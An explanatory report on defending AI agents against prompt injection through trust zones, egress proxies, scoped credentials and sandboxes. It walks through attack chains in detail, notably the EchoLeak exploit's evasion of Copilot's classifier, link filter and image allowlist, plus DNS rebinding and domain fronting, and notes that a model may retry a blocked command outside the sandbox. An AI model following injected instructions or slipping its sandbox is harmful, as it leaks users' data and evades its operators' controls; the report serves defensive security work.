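# Trust zones, egress restriction and data-access scoping for AI applications that read untrusted input

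## What are trust zones, egress and least privilege in an AI application?

Trust zones, egress restriction and least privilege limit the harm a computer system can do when one of its components fails or an attacker gains influence over it. A trust zone is a part of a system whose components share the same level of trust and the same permissions. A trust boundary is the line between two zones, where software checks whatever crosses. Egress is any outbound transfer from the system, such as a web request, an email, a domain name lookup, or a user's screen loading an image from someone else's server. Least privilege is the principle that a component should get only the access its task needs.

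These ideas come from ordinary computer security, and most are decades old. They matter for AI applications that read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers, because that text can change what the application does. Nobody yet knows how to prevent this every time, so builders also limit what the application can do if it happens.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text, by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence. An agent is a language model that surrounding software runs in a loop, so that its text can trigger actions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, calls this software a harness.

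*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The software first assembles a context window, the single sequence of text that the model will read. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the user's request, and any documents or search results the task needs. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, a structured request such as "fetch this page" or "look up this customer". If it produces a tool call, the software parses it, carries it out, adds the result to the context window and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an answer.

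The model never accesses the database or the network directly. The harness does that, using the application's credentials. This helps a defender because ordinary code runs between the model's request and its effect, and that code can block the request. But developers have to build in those checks, because a harness does not inherently provide any isolation, according to OpenAI's guide.

The problem starts in the context window. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything eventually gets glued together into one sequence of tokens. Lan and colleagues call this context flattening. A company's instructions and a paragraph from an unknown website end up side by side in the same text.

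Modern models use role tags, which mark where the system prompt, the user's message, the model's own reasoning or a tool's output begins and ends. The tags are also supposed to tell the model which instructions to follow. It should follow the system prompt over a user message when the two conflict, and it may use tool output as information but should never follow instructions in it.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal activations preserve the role labels. They wrapped identical copies of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the activations. Because the text was identical, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights are public. The classifier scored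 the model's reasoning as reasoning at 85% with the correct tags and 83% with no tags. The score was still 85% when the researchers wrapped the entire conversation in user tags, although nothing in it should then have counted as reasoning. The classifier also scored user-style text inside tool tags mostly as user text.

The model's internal representation of who is speaking depends much more on the style of the text than on its tags, and an attacker controls the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured confusion about the speaker was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The method needs access to a model's internals, so it is less clear how far these numbers apply to closed commercial models. Even if the numbers differ there, a builder cannot count on the tags.

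### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which instructions placed in content the model reads change what the application does. People often credit Willison with the term, which dates from 2022, but he points to a user called @himbodhisattva who had used it four months earlier. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) reports the simplest case, which Riley Goodside published. The prompt asked GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text was an order to ignore that request and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt.

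An injection is direct if the attacker types the text into the application himself, and indirect if he has no access to the application and leaves the text somewhere the application will pick it up. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve him for interview. The tool may act on it. The user need not have asked for the content. Lan and colleagues study assistants that automatically preview any link in a conversation, which puts the page's title and hidden description into the context window without anybody seeing them.

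People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which is an attempt to get past a model's safety training, typically by a user who wants text the vendor has tried to prevent. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's test for telling them apart: an attack is prompt injection only if the application has joined a trusted string to an untrusted one. Pillar Security, a vendor, notes that two standard catalogues of attacks, OWASP's list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, both file jailbreaking under prompt injection. The distinction still seems worth keeping because, as Willison observes, a developer who thinks prompt injection means tricking a chatbot into embarrassing its maker will conclude that it is the maker's problem. But with an agent, the developer's own users are the ones who lose data.

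Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database code into a web form and the database runs it. David C argues that the analogy is dangerous because SQL injection has a proper fix. With a parameterised query, the programmer sets the command in advance and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database engine can never interpret that input as a command. A language model cannot enforce this separation because it only predicts the next token and does not distinguish commands from data internally. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a comparable fix, and concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

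### The confused deputy

An agent that acts on an injected instruction uses permissions the application already has, so it doesn't need to bypass any access controls. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its legitimate authority on behalf of a party that lacks that authority.

The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the company had given the compiler permission to write in that directory. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging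 output replaced the billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler its extra permission. He concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the company and the user, and could not indicate which one a given request relied on. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises whoever holds it to write there. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not pass one for the billing file because he never had one.

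This remedy works for a compiler because separate parts of its code write statistics and debugging output, so a programmer can attach the right authority to each. An agent has no such separation, because the same model, reading the same context window, produces both the tool calls the user wanted and those that instructions in a web page caused. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends designing for that fact instead of hoping to train it away. Part of Hardy's remedy still applies, because builders can decide what authority to give an agent even if they can't prevent it from being confused.

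### Where zones and least privilege come from

Engineers usually trace least privilege to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out eight design principles for computers that many people share. They argued that least privilege limits the damage an accident or error can do and helps designers decide where to put internal barriers.

Another of the eight, fail-safe defaults, is what engineers now call default-deny. The system blocks everything except what a rule expressly permits, and the list of permitted destinations or actions is an allowlist. The argument for default-deny is that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator forgets an entry on an allowlist, legitimate work stops and somebody complains, whereas a forgotten entry on a list of prohibitions lets the access through, and quite possibly nobody notices.

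Their glossary also defines confinement, a precursor of egress restriction, as letting a borrowed program access data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. Restricting an agent's egress is much the same, with a language model in place of the borrowed program.

Network engineers applied similar thinking to whole groups of machines. A firewall passes or blocks traffic according to rules, and an organisation that puts one between its own network and the internet has created two zones. A single firewall at the boundary does little against an attacker who is already inside. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that such an attacker can move from machine to machine unhindered. They compare the area behind a checkpoint to an airport departure lounge, where everyone is trusted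 because they have passed security once, and call it an implicit trust zone. Because the checkpoint cannot apply any further policy beyond that point, they advise making the zone as small as possible and moving the checks close to each resource. Under this approach, called zero trust, a request is not trusted just because it came from inside the company network. The system decides on each request separately, grants the least privilege needed, and assumes that an attacker is already present.

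### When a component takes instructions from what it reads

Zero trust is very good at establishing which program made a request. For conventional software, that is most of what an access check needs to establish, because the program's code determines what it requests. But an agent can present a valid credential, from an approved machine, for a record it is entitled to read, and the request may have been prompted by a sentence in an email. This breaks a condition that Saltzer and Schroeder had already stated. Their principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access, and they pointed out that such checks depend on a foolproof way to identify where each request came from.

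David C reports a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. For trust zones, this means a context window should be trusted only as much as the least trusted text in it. Applied literally, the rule would give an assistant that reads mail from the general public only the public's permissions, so it could look up nothing. Most of the practical work is in getting close to the rule while keeping the application useful.

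That work depends on the difference between deterministic and probabilistic controls. A deterministic control is a restriction that ordinary code enforces without relying on a model's judgement, such as a network rule that drops every connection to a host outside an allowlist. A probabilistic control makes a bad outcome less likely but does not rule it out. Examples are a line in the system prompt telling the model to disregard instructions in emails, or a second model that looks for suspicious text. OpenAI's guide makes nearly the same distinction between enforced controls and advisory checks, and says an advisory check should never be the only protection against an effect that must not occur automatically. A deterministic control can still be wrong, because the code enforces any mistakes in the rule.

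An agent's blast radius is the harm still possible with the enforced restrictions in place, and it can be used to compare the worst cases of different designs. OpenAI's guide contrasts it with the reachable surface, which is all the data, actions and destinations the agent can access. In the guide's example, an agent summarises customer files and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply makes sending safer, but the agent has still read the sensitive file and may have another permitted way to disclose it.

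### A support assistant and its data flows

A company might use an agent to answer customer email. The agent reads incoming messages, looks up account records, fetches web pages and sends replies.

A message arrives, and the harness puts it in the context window below the company's standing instructions. The model produces a tool call for the customer's account, and the harness queries the database and adds the record to the context window. If the message links to a product page, the model produces a second tool call, and the harness requests the page from the internet and adds its text too. The model then drafts a reply, and the harness sends it to the mail server.

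By the time the model drafts that reply, its context window contains text from several hands:

| Text in the context window | Who could have written it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The company's developers | Trusted |
| Incoming email, including sender name and attachments | Anyone with an email address | Untrusted |
| Account fields that the company fills in, such as balance and order dates | The company's own systems | Trusted |
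| Free text in the account, such as delivery notes and past messages | The customer, or anyone who has written to support | Untrusted |
| Web page, including its title and hidden description | The site's owner, or anyone who can post or advertise there | Untrusted |

An outsider may have written the free text in the account months ago. This text is easy to overlook because it comes from the company's own database and so looks internal.

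Every page request is egress, as is the reply, because a web address can carry data in its path or query to whoever runs the receiving server. The name lookup before the request also sends data out. The assistant therefore combines private data, untrusted content and outside communication, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

Throughout this report, the assumed attacker can put content in front of the agent but has no login to the mail server, the database or the machine that runs the agent. The attacker may well be a customer of the company. Lan and colleagues assume much the same attacker, who controls some public web content but does not know the system prompt and cannot alter the agent's code or insert messages into the user's conversation. Dishonest employees and stolen passwords are also real dangers, but they need other defences.

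This attacker can target the support assistant by sending an email, or preparing a web page that some customer will link to, with text that tells the model to look up another person's account and put the details in a reply or a web address. If the harness holds one credential for the whole customer database and will fetch any address on the internet, the blast radius is every customer's record. If the credential covers only the account that the current message is about, the blast radius shrinks to that one record. A planted page could still get the model to send out that record in a web request, unless something also restricts where requests can go.

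## Why are untrusted input, sensitive data and open egress dangerous together?

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if four conditions hold: the attacker's text enters the context window, the model follows the instructions in it, private data is in the context window or within reach of a tool call, and some route carries that data out to the attacker. Builders can control all of these except the model's behavior with ordinary code, so much of the advice about agents is to check that no agent has untrusted input, sensitive data and open egress at once.

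### The chain in the support assistant

An attacker can steal another customer's data by sending the support assistant one email. He writes about a late parcel and, further down, instructs the model to look up the other customer's account and then open a page on his website, with the account details in the page's address. If the model follows these instructions, the harness, whose credential covers the whole database, carries out both tool calls. The attacker can then read the record in his web server's log without needing a reply to his email.

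Willison's *33 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a demonstration by the security company Cato Networks that starts in much the same way. An outsider submits a malicious support ticket, and an employee later handles it with AI tools connected to Atlassian's software.

The probability of theft is a product, with each factor conditional on the ones before it:

P(theft) = P(text enters) × P(model follows it) × P(data is reachable) × P(data gets out)

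If any factor is zero, the product is zero. Making a factor small helps much less, because the attacker can try again. If a filter stops 95% of malicious emails and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from failed attempts should do better. Willison criticizes products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web application security.

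Nobody knows how to eliminate the second factor, the model following the text. That leaves the other three, and removing each one has different drawbacks and leaves different harms possible.

Without untrusted input, the assistant would read only text that the company's own staff wrote. Outsiders could not plant instructions, so they could not exploit the database credential or the open web connection. The assistant could still leak data by mistake, and an attacker could still plant instructions in text that someone had wrongly classed as internal, such as the delivery notes in an account. This configuration is also nearly useless here, because the assistant's job is to read customers' email.

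Without access to sensitive data, the assistant would answer general questions from a published manual and hold no database credential. An injection could still succeed, but the attacker would find little to steal. They could, however, use the assistant to send phishing messages from a genuine company address.

Without egress, the assistant would read the email and the account and write a summary for an employee, on a screen that loads no outside images and shows no outside links. The data would have no direct way out. But the attacker could still get a false claim into the summary, such as that the customer has passed an identity check, and the employee may then send out the data.

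### The lethal trifecta

Willison described the lethal trifecta in full in a post of 16 June 2025. Its three parts are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data. Untrusted content here means any attacker-controlled text or image that could reach the model. He listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had reported this kind of theft since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat.

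Vendors fixed almost all of these, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. They can't do the same for users who assemble their own agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, makes it easy to add a tool that reads private files to an agent that already browses the web. Each tool may look harmless when the user adds it. A single tool can also supply all three parts. GitHub's MCP connector could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private code repositories, and publish proposed code changes. A builder therefore has to consider what the whole agent can do, because checking each tool separately will miss the combination.

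### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, turns this warning into a design rule. Meta took the name from Chromium's *Security* guidance for browser programmers, under which code should have at most two of three risky properties: it uses a memory-unsafe language, it processes untrustworthy input, or it runs without a sandbox. Meta's three properties for agents are:

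- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties within a session. Applying the limit per session makes sense because an injected instruction can affect every later tool call while it stays in the context window, and a new session starts with a fresh window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not run autonomously. It needs human approval or another reliable means of validation. Meta also allows some agents to switch configuration partway through a session, provided the switch breaks the attack path.

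Meta's main example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions to forward the inbox's private contents to the attacker. Meta gives three ways to stop this. Email-Bot could process mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. It could run in a test environment with no sensitive data or systems. Or it could read all mail but send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

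Meta's other examples show what each pair looks like in practice:

| Agent | Properties it keeps | How Meta restricts the other property |
|---|---|---|
| Public travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms bookings and payments. Web requests go only to addresses that trusted sources returned, never to addresses the agent constructed. |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a restrictive sandbox without the user's saved sessions. The agent gets little private information beyond the prompt, and the user learns how it might be shared. |
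| Fast internal coding agent | B and C | The system filters every data source by who wrote it, and people review false positives. |

Each of these agents still has some of the third property. The travel assistant still makes web requests, and the research assistant still has whatever the user typed into the prompt. Meta treats a property as absent once a control restricts it enough, so the classification is only as reliable as the control. For example, the ban on constructed addresses matters because an agent that can construct an address can put stolen data in it.

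The trifecta covers only data theft, while the Rule of Two also covers changes of state. If the support assistant can edit delivery addresses, an injected email could redirect another customer's parcel without any data leaving. Willison (2025) welcomed the addition in *New prompt injection papers* because the trifecta does not cover such attacks. The two also differ on what to do when an agent needs all three properties. Willison tells people who combine their own tools to avoid the trifecta entirely, whereas Meta permits all three under supervision.

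### Objections to the rule

Meta's diagram showed the three properties as overlapping circles and labelled every overlap of two circles "safe". Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) preserves a description of that version. Willison soon updated his post to object that untrusted input combined with the power to change state can do harm even when the agent has no private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

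Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied on Hacker News that property B covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B may freely write to and communicate with systems, but only those that don't matter to the user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

The reply answers Willison's objection, but it makes the rule stricter than the diagram suggests. If the support assistant can issue refunds but can't read any account, a builder who takes B to mean private data would count two properties and let it run alone. On Ayzenberg's reading, the payment system is sensitive, so the assistant has all three properties as soon as it reads a customer's email, and it needs supervision. That seems right. But B and C are then not really independent, because an agent that can make an important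 change necessarily has access to an important system.

Saved memory makes it harder to assess risk one session at a time, because notes can carry untrusted text into later sessions. In an annotated copy of Meta's post *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security researcher asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. He guesses that it doesn't, but thinks it would need to for agents that keep notes between sessions. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, explains that a poisoned memory entry loads again in every later session. An agent could read a hostile web page on Monday, save a note about it, and load that note on Tuesday in a session that its designer believed contained no untrusted text. The cautious approach is to treat a saved note as untrusted if the agent had read anything untrusted in the session where it saved the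 note.

Other critics doubt that two properties are enough for useful work. McKerchar writes that people want agents that read their data, understand outside information and take action, which requires all three properties. He has seen pilot projects fail because the agents were too constrained. A commenter in the Hacker News thread on Willison's post, *New prompt injection papers*, made a similar point and added that a busy reviewer supervising an agent would end up approving everything. Measurements of how often people approve harmful actions suggest that this is a real problem.

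Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other security principles, not a substitute for them. Following the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges, spam, or attackers who use agents to become more capable. It also doesn't prevent the less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. A design that follows the rule can still fail if, for instance, a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta also says that some agents people want will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes in which human approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

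### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could steal a company's internal data by emailing one of its employees. The flaw, which they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their mail, files, internal websites and chat history. For each question, Copilot searches these sources and adds relevant passages to the context window, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

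Outsiders could not use Copilot, but they could email people who did, so Copilot handled both private data and untrusted input by design. Microsoft had added a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove external links from answers, and a browser policy that limited where images could load from. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the researchers got past all three.

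The email first had to get past the classifier. The researchers phrased its instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier did not detect them. Copilot's searches also had to retrieve the email, which would happen only if it resembled the employee's question. So the researchers wrote a long email with sections on many subjects that employees ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each.

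When an employee asked about one of these subjects, Copilot put part of the email into the same context window as the company's internal material. The email contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in that window and write it into a web address. This could include earlier chat messages and any document Copilot had retrieved. The email also contained an instruction never to mention it, so the answer would not reveal where the instructions came from.

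To get the data out, the attack had to pass Copilot's filter for external links. The filter removed links in the usual form of Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting, but missed a less common form, so an attacker could get the data if the employee clicked a link. To remove the need for a click, the researchers used an image, which a browser loads automatically. The browser policy blocked the image request because the attacker's server was not on its allowlist. But the allowlist included a Microsoft Teams domain with a service that would fetch any address passed to it. The researchers sent the image request through that service, which passed the data on to the attacker's server.

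Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to act for it. This is the confused deputy again. Aim called it an "LLM scope violation". Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, saw no need for a new term, since prompt injection has always depended on the model's failure to account for where text came from.

The "zero-click" EchoLeak attack did not require the employee to click anything or open the email, but in Aim's demonstration the employee still asked Copilot about a subject in the email (SC Media, *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*). Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. That is hard to accept given Willison's list of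 earlier attacks on commercial products. Ravia makes the narrower and more plausible claim that in earlier attacks, either the user had to direct the assistant to the malicious content or the attacker could extract only very limited data.

EchoLeak was a demonstration, and Microsoft reported no affected customers. McKerchar says most of the well-known examples are still demonstrations, but he cites a Google study of public web pages that found a 32% rise in malicious injection attempts between November 2025 and February 2026.

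### How Microsoft fixed it

Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft first tried unsuccessfully to block the attack's pathways across the affected applications. TechSpot reports that a fix was ready by April but that further vulnerabilities delayed it in May, while The Decoder reports that Microsoft released a first fix in April. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix, which Microsoft applied on its own servers, to May. Customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June.

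Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes, although both records describe an attack that needs no privileges or user interaction.

Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common form of link from incoming external content. They also mention reports of new options to stop Copilot from using messages from outside the organisation in some contexts, though it would then miss some relevant information. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it was adding further layers of defence, and in July Microsoft (2025) listed deterministic blocking of known exfiltration methods among its protections. Keeping outside messages away from the model removes the untrusted input. Blocking known exfiltration methods only makes it harder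 for data to leave, because the model can still follow an instruction in an email and could send data out by an unknown method. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* records a later Copilot flaw that also let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network, and Microsoft fixed that one on its servers too.

### Which link to remove

Builders usually restrict outbound communication first. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, considers it by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful. An email assistant has to read email and a support assistant needs account data, but neither often needs to contact an unapproved server. Restricting outbound requests also works regardless of how the attacker worded the instructions or which document contained them. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes this approach.

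EchoLeak shows how much work it can take to block every route by which data could leave, as a builder who relies on this defense must do. Microsoft had restricted both links and images, but one overlooked notation and one overly permissive service on an approved domain were enough to defeat the restrictions.

Removing data access is the better choice when outside communication is the agent's main job. A research agent can't work from a short list of approved websites if its task is to find new ones. But it can usually work without the user's mailbox, so an attacker who can send data out gets very little. The same reasoning applies to credentials. Willison advises that any cloud credentials a coding agent can access should belong to non-production accounts with strict spending limits. In August 2026 he wrote that he wanted to put more effort into running agents without access to harmful data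 or tools, partly because the latest models had become so good at finding ways through firewalls.

Removing untrusted input makes the most sense when an agent can make serious changes and its work doesn't depend on outsiders. Closing egress would not stop an injected instruction from deleting a production database, because the deletion does harm without sending any data out. An internal coding agent can often do its job using only material that colleagues wrote. After EchoLeak, Ensar Seker of the security company SOCRadar recommended in SC Media that organisations stop assistants like Copilot from taking in external email. Employees who mainly ask about internal documents would lose little, but those who want help with their correspondence would lose most of the benefit.

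Filtering by sender also protects less than it appears to, because a trusted colleague can forward a stranger's message. The filter has to establish who wrote each piece of text, which is much harder than checking who sent the message.

For the support assistant, the practical choice is to let it keep reading the customer's email and to restrict its data access and egress. The harness can limit the database credential to that customer's account, limit web requests to the company's own product pages, and send replies only to the address already on the account. The reply is still egress, but an injected instruction could then do no more than send a customer their own record. If the company later adds a refund tool, the assistant will be able to change a sensitive system, and a person will have to approve the refunds.

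## How is outbound traffic restricted when an agent runs code?

In the support assistant, the harness makes every web request itself, so it can check each address against an allowlist before connecting. This check isn't enough for a coding agent, which also runs commands through the harness. A command can start other programs, which can open network connections without another tool call. The harness may receive only a request to run the project's tests, while one of the tests sends a file to an outside server.

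*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, explains that an application can check a command before it starts but cannot control the programs the command then launches. Builders therefore run commands in a sandbox, where the operating system limits file, process and network access for every program, including those a command launches.

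### One request from the sandbox to the internet

Suppose a user has turned on the sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. While fixing a bug in a Python project, the agent runs pip, Python's package installer, to download a library from pypi.org.

pip has no direct route to the internet. On Linux, according to Anthropic's current documentation, the command runs in its own network namespace, a separate set of network interfaces with no connection to the real network. On macOS, the system's Seatbelt framework blocks connections other than the one to the sandbox's proxy.

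This egress proxy is a relay outside the sandbox through which all outbound traffic must pass. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the post that launched the feature, describes connecting the sandbox to the proxy through a Unix domain socket, a channel between processes on one machine that doesn't use the network. Claude Code sets environment variables that give the proxy's address, and pip, curl and many other tools read them. A malicious program can ignore these variables, but its connection then fails because it has no other route. The proxy has to run outside the sandbox because code inside could otherwise change the allowlist or shut the proxy down.

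pip asks the proxy for pypi.org on port 443, and the proxy compares the hostname with its allowlist, which starts empty. By default, Claude Code asks the user about a new host, but a setting called strictAllowlist makes the proxy refuse it outright. The list contains names because large services often change their numeric addresses or share them with unrelated sites.

The proxy looks up a domain's IP address only after the domain name has passed its check. The order matters because a program can put stolen data in a name it looks up, and whoever runs the name server for that domain can read it. Code in the sandbox can't bypass the proxy by sending lookups directly, because Claude Code blocks UDP, the protocol most lookups use. NVIDIA's Red Team recommends limiting lookups to designated resolvers to prevent the same kind of leak.

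The proxy then checks the address that the name resolved to. Whoever controls a domain name can point it at any address, including one inside the user's own network, and can change it at any time (an attack called DNS rebinding). Since the proxy has network access that the sandbox lacks, it could become another confused deputy, connecting to internal services on behalf of code that can't reach them. Claude Code's proxy therefore refuses a name that resolves only to local addresses. These include 127.0.0.1, which is the machine itself, and 169.254.169.254, where the large cloud providers run a metadata service. This service gives programs on a cloud machine information about the machine, often including temporary credentials for the company's cloud account, so an agent that can reach it may get access that nobody meant to give it.

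Web security engineers call this kind of attack server-side request forgery. In *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026) built a test application called TicketOracle and tried to make seven models send such requests in five scenarios. The models differed substantially in how easily they could be made to do this, but they traced the vulnerability to the application around the model. Blocking the address is a deterministic control that works with any of the models.

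Private addresses, such as those beginning with 10, are harder to restrict because companies use them for internal services that an agent may legitimately need. These services often trust any request from inside the network, which is the implicit trust zone that zero trust is meant to shrink. Claude Code lets an allowed hostname resolve to a private address. OpenShell, an open-source sandbox runtime from NVIDIA, is stricter. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, it blocks private addresses unless the operator has declared the exact hostname or permitted the address range. No setting can unblock loopback addresses or link-local addresses, which include the metadata service's address.

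Claude Code's address check is also recent: before version 2.1.284, the proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. The check still doesn't apply when a program gives a numeric address instead of a name. In that case, the allowlist or the permission mode determines whether the connection is allowed. The check also doesn't apply to traffic that continues through a corporate proxy, because that proxy does its own lookup, so the company has to block the metadata address there.

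### What the proxy can see

Most web traffic is encrypted. When pip connects through a proxy, it first sends an unencrypted request naming the host and port, then sets up an encrypted connection to that host. A proxy that doesn't decrypt this connection can apply rules only to the host and port.

The proxy relies on the program to name the host it is connecting to. Many websites share the servers of a content delivery network, so a program can name a permitted site to the proxy and then request a different one inside the encrypted connection, a technique called domain fronting. Anthropic warns that this may work against Claude Code's proxy, which doesn't decrypt traffic by default.

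To read the request, the proxy has to impersonate the website. It presents its own certificate for pypi.org, reads what pip sends, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. pip accepts the certificate only if the sandbox is set up to trust the authority that signed it. OpenShell does this by default, with a temporary authority for each sandbox. It also requires the site named inside the request to match the destination, which should stop simple domain fronting.

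A proxy that decrypts traffic can filter requests by HTTP method, which is GET for fetching a page and usually POST for submitting data, and by path, the part of the address after the hostname. The documentation for *network proxy*, the egress proxy in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes a limited mode that permits only GET and two similar methods. In this mode, the proxy blocks any HTTPS connection it can't decrypt, because it can't check the method. Permitting only GET makes it harder to change anything on the receiving server, but a request can still send data out in its address.

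Outbound traffic doesn't reliably identify the program that sent it, so a sandbox has to identify the program separately. OpenShell identifies the program file behind each connection, records the file's cryptographic fingerprint on first use, and refuses later connections if the fingerprint changes. In NVIDIA's example, pip may connect to pypi.org, and gh (GitHub's command-line tool) may connect to GitHub's API, but neither may connect to the other's destination.

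| Rule | Proxy that does not decrypt | Proxy that decrypts |
|---|---|---|
| Host and port | Yes, but the program can claim a false host | Yes, and the proxy can compare the host with the one inside the request |
| Method and path | No | Yes |
| Calling program | Only if the sandbox identifies it | Only if the sandbox identifies it |

### A default-deny policy for a coding task

For the bug fix, the agent needs to install Python packages and read the project's issues on GitHub. A policy for this can be very short:

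| Program | Host and port | Method | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip | pypi.org and files.pythonhosted.org, 443 | GET | Any |
| gh | api.github.com, 443 | GET | /repos/example-co/shop/ and below |
| Anything else | Deny | Deny | Deny |

pip's request for the library matches the first row. The name resolves to a public address, the method is GET, and the proxy forwards the request. The downloaded package may itself contain malicious code that runs during installation, but that code runs in the sandbox under the same policy.

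Suppose one of the project's files contains an injected instruction, and the agent follows it by writing a script that tries to send the project's passwords to collector.example. No row permits this host, so the proxy refuses the connection without looking up the hostname, and the passwords stay in the sandbox.

The instruction could instead be for the agent to post the passwords as a comment on one of the project's GitHub issues. gh would then send a POST request to api.github.com. The program, host, port and path match the second row, but the method doesn't. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic would forward this request because it can't see the method.

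The rule for pip may also cover any Python script the agent writes. Pip is a Python program, so the operating system may report that the Python interpreter opened the connection, and the rule would then have to name the interpreter.

### Claude Code's sandbox

Anthropic introduced a sandbox for Claude Code in October 2025, largely because the tool asked permission so often that users risked approving requests without reading them. The sandbox restricts what commands can access, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands can't reach any website until the user or a setting permits it. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but the launch post doesn't explain how Anthropic counted them or include a test of whether the sandbox stopped attacks.

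Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If it is turned on but can't start, because a component is missing or the platform isn't supported, Claude Code runs the commands without it. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, an earlier edition of the documentation, adds that the user sees a warning. Running the commands anyway is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. It lets developers keep working, but on a server there may be nobody to read the warning. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start.

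A command that starts in the sandbox can also end up running outside it, because the model may retry it without the sandbox if a restriction makes it fail. Depending on the permission mode, a person or a classifier reviews the retry, or nobody does. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the retry runs without a prompt and the proxy also lets commands reach unlisted hosts, unless the user has turned on a strict allowlist. To make the sandbox a reliable barrier, an administrator also has to disable these retries.

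The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, so the sandbox's allowlist doesn't limit it. Local MCP servers and hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set points in a session, have the user's full access. NVIDIA's Red Team considers this partial coverage common among coding agents and recommends putting everything the agent starts inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* gives the same advice for unattended work, and Anthropic publishes a separate runtime that wraps the whole process.

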